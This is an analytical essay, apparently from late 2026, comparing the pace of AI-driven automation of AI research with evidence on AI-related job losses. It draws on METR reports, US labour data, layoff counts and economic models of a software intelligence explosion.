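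DeepMind's leadership soon sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

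Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can help a great deal with building a model even if the overall trend stays the same, for example because each improvement has become harder to find. The most recent gains might also have come too late for the report to include. But he gave no figure to compare with the steady index, so the October measurements should count for more than the interview.

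### Judgement still lags behind

The evidence of acceleration comes mainly from tasks that a computer or an expert can grade, and AI does much worse when nobody has defined success in advance. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The tests included tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's earlier set, and more open-ended work.

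In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that METR included because it calls for judgement.

The failure at designing tests matters for research automation because AI companies need tests to find out whether a new idea works. OpenAI lists writing them as a step in its research process and points out that a failure at any step can hold up all the others. A researcher might still get useful tests from an agent by explaining what makes a good test and rejecting the agent's first ten attempts. But this takes judgement that AI would have to supply itself if it worked alone.

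AI is improving quickly at difficult tasks with clear results. Anthropic reported in June that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as Tom's Hardware noted. But even a loosely specified coding task usually produces a program that someone can run, whereas it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

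### Partial automation, and how far it is from parity

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind now routinely use AI to assist their research. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic measurably, by a factor of about two if METR's central estimate is right. OpenAI may also have seen a measurable speed-up, but DeepMind's figures showed no sign of one in October. AI's share of the work is growing quickly, but all three companies still rely on people to direct it.

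Nobody has shown that the automation of AI research has reached adequacy, the point at which AI would make some progress if all the human researchers left. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though adequacy requires less than that. Researchers described "signs of life", early indications that AI might make such contributions soon.

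Parity is a much higher bar, and METR's estimates suggest roughly how high. On a scale where Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its current pace is 2, people without AI would now manage about 1.2 if AI accounts for 80% of the increase. To reach parity, AI would have to match that with no human researchers, sustaining at least 60% of the company's current pace. The true bar may be somewhat lower, since people working without AI would now face harder problems than they did in 2025. Still, models that can't design one useful test for METR are unlikely to be able to run more than half of Anthropic's research by themselves.

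## How many jobs AI has displaced by late 2026

American unemployment fell during the year in which AI research sped up. The rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Employers weren't hiring much, though. They cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000.

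The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 1 million people over the year, as Rainey reports. Subtracting the unemployed from the labour force gives the number of people with jobs:

November 2025: 171.5 million − 7.8 million = 163.7 million

November 2026: 170.5 million − 6.9 million = 163.6 million

Employment was about the same at the end of the year as at the start. If the million people missing from the labor force had kept looking for work without finding any, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6%.

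AI probably isn't the main reason the labour force shrank. Bill Adams, a bank economist whom Carbonaro quotes, points to an ageing workforce and less immigration, which let the US keep unemployment low while adding very few jobs. AI may have discouraged some of the people who left, but the national figures can't show how many.

### People the unemployment rate misses

The government counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks. This leaves out people who have given up looking and most graduates who go back to university because nobody will hire them. A trained accountant who ends up working in a shop counts as employed. If AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer people, it could eliminate a lot of jobs without raising the unemployment rate much.

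One way to look for such losses is to compare the number of jobs with the number expected from past growth. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that does this for white-collar work. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The researchers say most of the missing workers were never hired.

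They also warn that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The old trend is also hard to match because the labour force was growing then and is shrinking now. But a smaller labour force doesn't explain why white-collar jobs declined while other jobs increased.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the share in occupations highly exposed to AI should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which presents the lab's first results, reports that this share hardly moved in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The mix as a whole changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before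 ChatGPT.

The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The method can rule out a very large effect, but the researchers accept that it might miss a small one. For example, if law firms hired experienced lawyers instead of new graduates, the method could miss the change because the share of lawyers in the workforce would stay the same.

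Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. He compared workers in occupations where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks with workers in less exposed occupations. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment had not risen faster among the more exposed workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year either.

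McCrory's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. McCrory's finding makes the early end of that timeline look very unlikely, but it doesn't refute the warning, because most of the five years are still to come.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research and co-written by former Bureau of Labor Statistics head Erika McEntarfer, gives comparable figures. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

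All these comparisons of unemployment leave out some of the people whom weaker hiring would hurt first. The government's survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it assigns no occupation to graduates who have never had one.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The best evidence that AI may be displacing workers comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Three Stanford economists used its monthly records on millions of workers to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs (Fortune, 2025). The November version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), put the fall at 16%. Both estimates control for changes at each firm, so a company that cut all its departments equally wouldn't add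 to the gap.

The latest figure is 19%, for June 2026. It comes from a simpler measure, which gave 15% a year earlier, so one shouldn't read the 13%, 16% and 19% as a single series. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also give the changes behind it. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three:

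1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If the exposed occupations had lost no young workers, the gap would still be about 9%. Some of that growth probably has little to do with AI. In an interview with Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Chandar gave the example of home health aides, an occupation where young workers' employment was growing. An ageing population needs more home health aides regardless of AI.

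Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's hiring have also become more sensitive to the details of the analysis. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers.

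The gap seems to have opened because firms hired fewer young people, with little increase in dismissals. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

### New graduates

Studies disagree about whether AI has hurt graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by subject. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

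Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when AI use was widespread enough for its effects to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

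The two results are compatible. If the most exposed subjects account for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall in their employment lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who settle for badly paid work also don't appear in the unemployment figures. But Fairlie and Wu's result makes it unlikely that many graduates have given up looking for work because of AI.

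AI might also lower wages without eliminating jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations with heavy use of Claude, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found an effect mostly on employment, with little on base pay. The largest declines Edlich and Slok found were among service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so AI may not be responsible for all of the slowdown.

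### Why else would firms hire fewer young people?

The main rival explanation is interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised them by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023. When borrowing is expensive, firms put off expanding, and the easiest way to save on staff is to stop hiring, which mostly affects people at the start of their careers.

The early timing fits this explanation well. In *The Trouble with Timing*, Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that nearly half of the decline among software engineers and customer service workers, two of the Stanford study's main examples, had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused that, firms would have had to work out how to replace junior staff with it within about six months of ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were still quite bad at most office work. Iscenko and Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI,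 but their argument about dates doesn't depend on trusting Google. They also date the start of the decline to several months before ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) responds that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain why young workers in AI-exposed occupations have done so much worse than others. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. According to SIEPR, once the paper controls for other explanations, the decline in their employment becomes notable only in 2024. By then AI was much better and more firms were using it.

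AI probably had little to do with the fall in 2022 and 2023. It has probably contributed to the widening since 2024, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Over-hiring during the pandemic could have had a similar effect, since it left many technology firms with little reason to recruit afterwards. Remote work may matter too, because new employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, which makes experienced applicants more attractive. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of this in 2026, when unemployment was related to how easily an occupation's work could be done remotely.

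The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compared five possible causes of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025. It found that a general decline in job openings mattered most. Demand for AI-related jobs mattered less, though it had a meaningful effect on new graduates. However, if AI led firms to advertise fewer jobs, this method would count some of AI's effect as part of the general decline.

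### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up from 43,994 in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news article on Challenger's data. The article also reports 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of the year, and 214,218 since Challenger began tracking them in 2023.

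The yearly figures look less alarming when one includes the other cuts. Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% compared with the same months of 2025, but total cuts fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These percentages imply roughly the following:

| January to November | Blamed on AI | Other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 55,000 | 1,095,000 | 1,150,000 |
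| 2026 | 142,000 | 536,000 | 678,000 |

Some of the increase may come from companies blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, since reorganising around AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. SIEPR adds that some companies cut staff to free up money for AI investment. AI is in a sense a cause of those layoffs, but they don't count as displacement because AI isn't doing the work of the people who leave.

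Challenger's count can also be too low, because it misses most small firms and freelancers, as well as companies that quietly leave posts empty. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology firms in citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. Such plans are harder to dismiss as an excuse for over-hiring in Silicon Valley, though the jobs would disappear over several years, and factory machinery rather than AI may replace some of them.

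### Jobs that AI has created

The Economist was more optimistic in September 2026, in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. Unemployment was lower than in almost 90% of months over the past half-century, and the gap between young workers' unemployment and the overall rate was close to its lowest in decades. The magazine estimated, in a figure quoted by Reece (2026), that AI had created around 1 million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023.

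*One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026) describes two main parts of the estimate. Industries that build and equip datacentres employed about 320,000 more people than their earlier trend implied, and employment of engineers, software developers, data scientists and similar professionals was about 730,000 above trend. AI is fairly clearly responsible for the datacentre jobs, but it is much less obvious that it created all the professional ones. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) notes The Economist's own caution that not every job can be attributed to AI.

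The comparison also makes AI's effect on jobs look better than it should, because it counts gains as jobs above trend but losses as announced layoffs. Measured against trend, the losses would include the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which is more than the million that AI supposedly created. That would overstate the losses from AI, since AI probably caused only some of the shortfall. The data don't show whether AI has so far added or removed jobs overall, but a large net loss looks unlikely.

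Evidence from individual companies is encouraging too, but hard to interpret. Noahpinion cites a study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens in which companies that adopted more AI tended to hire more people, including for entry-level jobs. SIEPR puts the adopters' employment growth at 10% over two years. But growing companies may have more money to spend on AI. Adopters may also take customers from competitors, whose job losses wouldn't appear in the adopters' figures.

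### Software developers

Software development is the large occupation closest to AI research, and AI is better at coding than at most office work. If AI were about to displace workers in many occupations, developers should be among the first to lose their jobs.

The number of software developers has grown so far. Ip (2026), in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now*, reported that it was up 5% in January. A Federal Reserve paper from March, cited by SIEPR, found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before. In the year to July, online job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations.

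Employment among young developers has declined in ADP's records since late 2022, while among older developers it has been stable or growing. If experienced programmers can delegate routine coding to AI, a company has less use for beginners, but it still needs people who know what to build and can tell when the code is wrong.

As with the bookkeepers, developer employment holds up only if demand for software grows as fast as each developer's output. Demand has grown fast enough so far, partly because companies are building so many AI products, but it might not keep up if AI agents learned to do most of the work that still needs people.

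Developer employment is therefore some evidence against the view that broad job losses would come before the automation of AI research. In 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably, largely through coding, but it had not shrunk the programming workforce elsewhere. However, the employment figures mostly predate the models released in the autumn, and other employers have had less time than Anthropic to reorganise around AI.

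### Outside the United States

Danish researchers have some of the best data because they can link workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers in exposed occupations mostly moved to new tasks, which fits the American pattern of stable employment among people who already have jobs. SIEPR reports that AI had not yet affected Danish workers' hours or earnings either.

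The British evidence looks more like the Stanford results. SIEPR cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed British occupations, beginning in 2022. But the Bank of England was also raising interest rates quickly that year, so it's hard to tell whether AI or higher rates weakened hiring.

Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia answered a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. SmarterArticles reports that more than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of 0.7% in future. If all American employers cut headcount by that much, about 1.1 million jobs would disappear, which would raise the unemployment rate by at most 0.7 percentage points.

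### How far job loss has gone

A survey of workers gives a much higher number than the layoff announcements. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If the same share applied to everyone with a job, that would be nearly 5 million people. About 9% of respondents credited AI with a promotion.

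| Measure | Number | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Announced layoffs that employers blamed on AI since 2023 | 214,218 | 0.13% |
| White-collar jobs missing compared with the old trend | 1.5 million | 0.9% |
| Workers who say they lost a job to AI since 2023 | About 5 million | 2.9% |

The 5 million figure is probably far too high. It depends on about 38 people in the sample, and workers often don't know why their employer let them go. If none of the 5 million had found new work, they would make up most of the country's unemployed. The layoff count is probably too low, and AI caused an unknown part of the white-collar shortfall. A plausible guess for gross displacement, including people firms would otherwise have hired, is between a few hundred thousand and about a million.

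In the US, hiring has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, mostly for young people. AI has also led to some layoffs, but no large occupation has clearly shrunk because of them. Job losses are still far short of mass displacement. A two-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate from its November level would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed people, roughly 16 times the number of layoffs employers have blamed on AI since 2023.

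## How AI progress and adoption speed together decide the order

By late 2026 AI had probably doubled the pace of research at one company, while employers had blamed it for layoffs equal to about 0.13% of the American labour force. The automation of research is clearly ahead of job losses so far, but either could still reach an advanced stage first. Research could become fully automated within a year or stay partly automated for a decade, and employers could take anywhere from two to twenty years to make full use of the AI that research produces.

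### From partial to full automation

AI takes over the easy parts of research first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robots can reach only the low branches, doubling their number would clear those branches sooner, but people would still have to pick the high ones. Similarly, agents can already contribute to frontier research on their own, but they find only the easier improvements.

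This can produce a burst of progress that later dies down, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI made the step a million times as efficient, training would be just under twice as efficient. Some steps also have natural limits. For example, code that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can become at most twice as fast.

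The speed-up at Anthropic could therefore fade unless AI also learns to do the harder parts, which may take a lot of new training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that data on coding is abundant, but very little data shows how a good researcher decides what to try. If models keep generalising poorly from their training, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

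On the other hand, research on the remaining obstacles gets faster as AI improves. Forethought, a research organisation, guesses that by the time AI reaches parity, people and AI together might make progress ten times as fast as people alone, because they are good at different things. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simple model to put a date on the whole process. According to METR's *Notes*, it has only eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

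### The software feedback loop

The software behind AI, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model, can improve fast. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the best image recognition algorithms in 2017 needed 1/18 of the computing power required for the same results in 2012.

Now suppose AI has replaced all the researchers and the company buys no more chips. Better software makes each AI researcher smarter or able to run on less computing power, so the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

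Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this with three equations. S is the level of software:

growth of S = constant × (research input)^λ × S^(1 − β)

research input = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

labour = constant × S

The last equation closes the loop, since better software means more research labour. λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and α is the weight of labour, as in Cotra's calculation. With compute fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden define

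r = λα ÷ β

which is roughly how many times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows down.

A small difference in β can greatly change how long later doublings take. In an invented example, λα is 0.6 and the first doubling takes two months. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the eleventh takes one month. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, so the eleventh takes nearly six months.

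Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They also estimate that automating the research would at once make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Software can't improve forever, so they add a ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point and let r fall to zero as software approaches it. After running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, they get the following chances:

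| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Getting from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to ChatGPT took roughly three years. The table combines progress from software and chips, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its own progress to match the first row.

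They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures. It starts well beyond the point where AI matches human researchers, with AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally good copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It also assumes that nobody slows progress by pausing to check whether the new systems are safe. But it leaves out the chips a real company would keep buying, which would speed progress up.

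The feedback loop in which automated AI research speeds up AI progress can't explain why research would be automated before other work, because the loop starts only once research is automated. After that, a strong loop might produce AI able to do most other jobs within a year or so. However, a weaker version of the loop is already running, because AI helps researchers before it can replace them.

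### When experiments run short of chips

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research would speed up AI progress very much. In their essay for Epoch AI, they argue that research labour and experiments probably complement each other, so a large number of AI systems doing research would soon be waiting for experimental results.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra units of one can't make up for any shortage of the other, as with left and right shoes. Above 1, a company can make up for almost any shortage. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

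Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument with a standard formula, giving both inputs equal weight:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Holding compute at 1 and increasing labour gives these speeds:

| ρ (elasticity) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
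|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (0.7) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 (1) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

In the top row, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would then slow again.

The first column barely depends on the elasticity. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's labour uplift had reached about 10 by October, and at that level a company with a hard bottleneck would look much like one without. METR's measurement of a doubling at Anthropic is therefore almost no help in judging how far the loop could go.

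Forethought gives many reasons to think that AI research is less constrained than a factory. Estimates from manufacturing usually come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase extrapolates far beyond the data. They also describe firms that hired more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Unlike a washing machine factory, an AI company can test many of its ideas on small versions of its product. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

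Sceptics can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has been falling for ten years without slowing progress. This is a good reply, though companies also hired many researchers over those years, which may have hidden some of the slowdown.

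Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that case, chips would hardly limit the early stages of the loop but could well stop it later. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could make training at least 100,000 times as efficient within a year without new hardware.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure the elasticity directly but does not settle the matter, because its two estimates conflict. It uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The first estimate, based on these changes alone, is 2.58, which would mean no bottleneck. The second also accounts for the growth of models, which made near-full-size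 experiments more expensive even as computing got cheaper. That estimate is about zero, which would mean that extra staff cannot make up for a lack of computing.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. If the true ratio also changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be badly wrong.

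AI researchers who spoke to Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected both sides to be partly right. They predicted that experiments would be a bottleneck but that AI could learn much more from each one, for example by designing it better or running it at a smaller scale.

Two other limits could matter even if AI companies find ways around the shortage of chips for experiments. First, some algorithmic improvements help only when a company also trains larger models. Forethought concedes that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r should be halved, which would lower the median from 1.2 to 0.6 and stop the acceleration. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,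 points out that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change before they can improve on it. AI agents are probably easier to coordinate than people, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, have tried to work out how strong the loop is today. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. The answer depends on three quantities:

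return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last quantity at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

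With these numbers, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take the same amount of time even though it is harder.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had good evidence that AI made engineers faster. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos was real, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%.

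However, 9% is an average, and the early points may have been worth much less than the recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, each would have been worth about 15%. The economists think the return has been rising. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

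The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and more chips lead to better AI. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if better software alone isn't enough to sustain the acceleration, but only as fast as customers pay for AI and manufacturers build chips.

### Would an automated researcher be able to do other jobs?

A strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that other employers pay for. They think a near-term runaway acceleration is more likely in the narrow ability than in the broad ones. AI might then transform mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at managing an office.

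Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI that improved itself inside a datacentre would keep getting better at tests without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

He starts by observing that models become good at what they get to practise. Coding is unusual because the internet is full of actual code, while for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Learning to run a company that way is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Claude, for instance, writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

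Reed argues that even better algorithms that learn from much less data wouldn't help when there is no relevant data at all. He also doesn't think AI could simulate the practice it needs, because it couldn't tell whether the simulation was right. Even in coding, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark. The problem is worse in business, where customers often don't know what they want until somebody offers it to them.

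If Reed is right, AI companies will have to deploy their models in one industry after another and learn from the results, which would be slow and expensive. He suggests the companies might even take over whole industries instead of waiting for existing firms to share their data.

Forethought gives the best answer to Reed by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained on chess is useless at Go, but the training method behind AlphaZero works for both. The transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers would therefore need to invent a method that learns a new job from about as many examples as a person needs, instead of teaching AI every job in advance. Companies could gather that much data in a few months.

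Reed anticipated this argument and doubted that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But AI companies already have customers in law, finance and many other fields, and could test a new learning method on some of those customers' work.

Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow the loop down. Today's models learned about the transformer from a huge number of human explanations and examples, which wouldn't exist for something AI had just invented. Once AI is better than people, companies also can't improve it by hiring experts to demonstrate their work. Forethought therefore expects each step to take longer, perhaps by 50%, but progress can still accelerate if the delay is similar at every step.

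Forethought's reply is convincing about AI produced by a successful feedback loop, but less so about AI that has just reached parity with human researchers. Forethought expects AI at that stage to be worse than people at learning from a few examples, and to make up for it with speed, numbers and an enormous amount of training data about AI research. Such a system could replace most of a company's researchers and still be poor at jobs it had never practised. In both accounts AI research is automated before most other work, but they differ on whether the gap lasts months or many years.

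Mass displacement doesn't require AI that can do every job, though. About 5 million lost jobs would raise unemployment by three percentage points, and many of those could be in office work that models already do fairly well. Employers could cut that many jobs with somewhat better versions of today's AI if they adopted it quickly enough.

### A timing example

A simple calculation shows how quickly would be enough. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast. Suppose that:

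- AI could do much of the work in 30% of jobs.
- At full adoption, employers would eliminate a quarter of those jobs, and the people who lost them would stay unemployed.
- Adoption now stands at 10%.
- Mass displacement means that AI accounts for three percentage points of unemployment.

At full adoption AI would eliminate 30% × 25% = 7.5% of jobs, so mass displacement requires 3 ÷ 7.5 = 40% adoption.

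New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant users are left. If T is the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90% adoption, the time to get from 10% to a share *a* is:

years = T × ln(9*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) ÷ 4.39

Adoption reaches 40% after 3.3 years if T is eight years, and after 0.8 years if T is two. If employers eliminate only an eighth of the exposed jobs, mass displacement needs 80% adoption, which takes 6.5 years if T is eight and 1.6 years if T is two.

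The table compares these times with two dates for full automation of AI research, the point at which AI could replace all the researchers at a leading company. The later date is close to what Kwa's model predicts.

| Exposed jobs lost | Adoption from 10% to 90% | Mass displacement after | Research automated in 1 year | Research automated in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8 years | 3.3 years | Research first, by 2.3 years | Jobs first, by 1.7 years |
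| A quarter | 2 years | 0.8 years | Jobs first, by 0.2 years | Jobs first, by 4.2 years |
| An eighth | 8 years | 6.5 years | Research first, by 5.5 years | Research first, by 1.5 years |
| An eighth | 2 years | 1.6 years | Research first, by 0.6 years | Jobs first, by 3.4 years |

If AI research takes only a year to automate, job losses come first only when adoption is fast and employers cut many of the exposed jobs. Even then, they come first by only about ten weeks. That lead disappears if the three-point rise in unemployment is measured from today's rate instead of from zero, because adoption would have to reach 50%. If research takes five years to automate, job losses come first unless adoption is slow and employers cut few of the exposed jobs.

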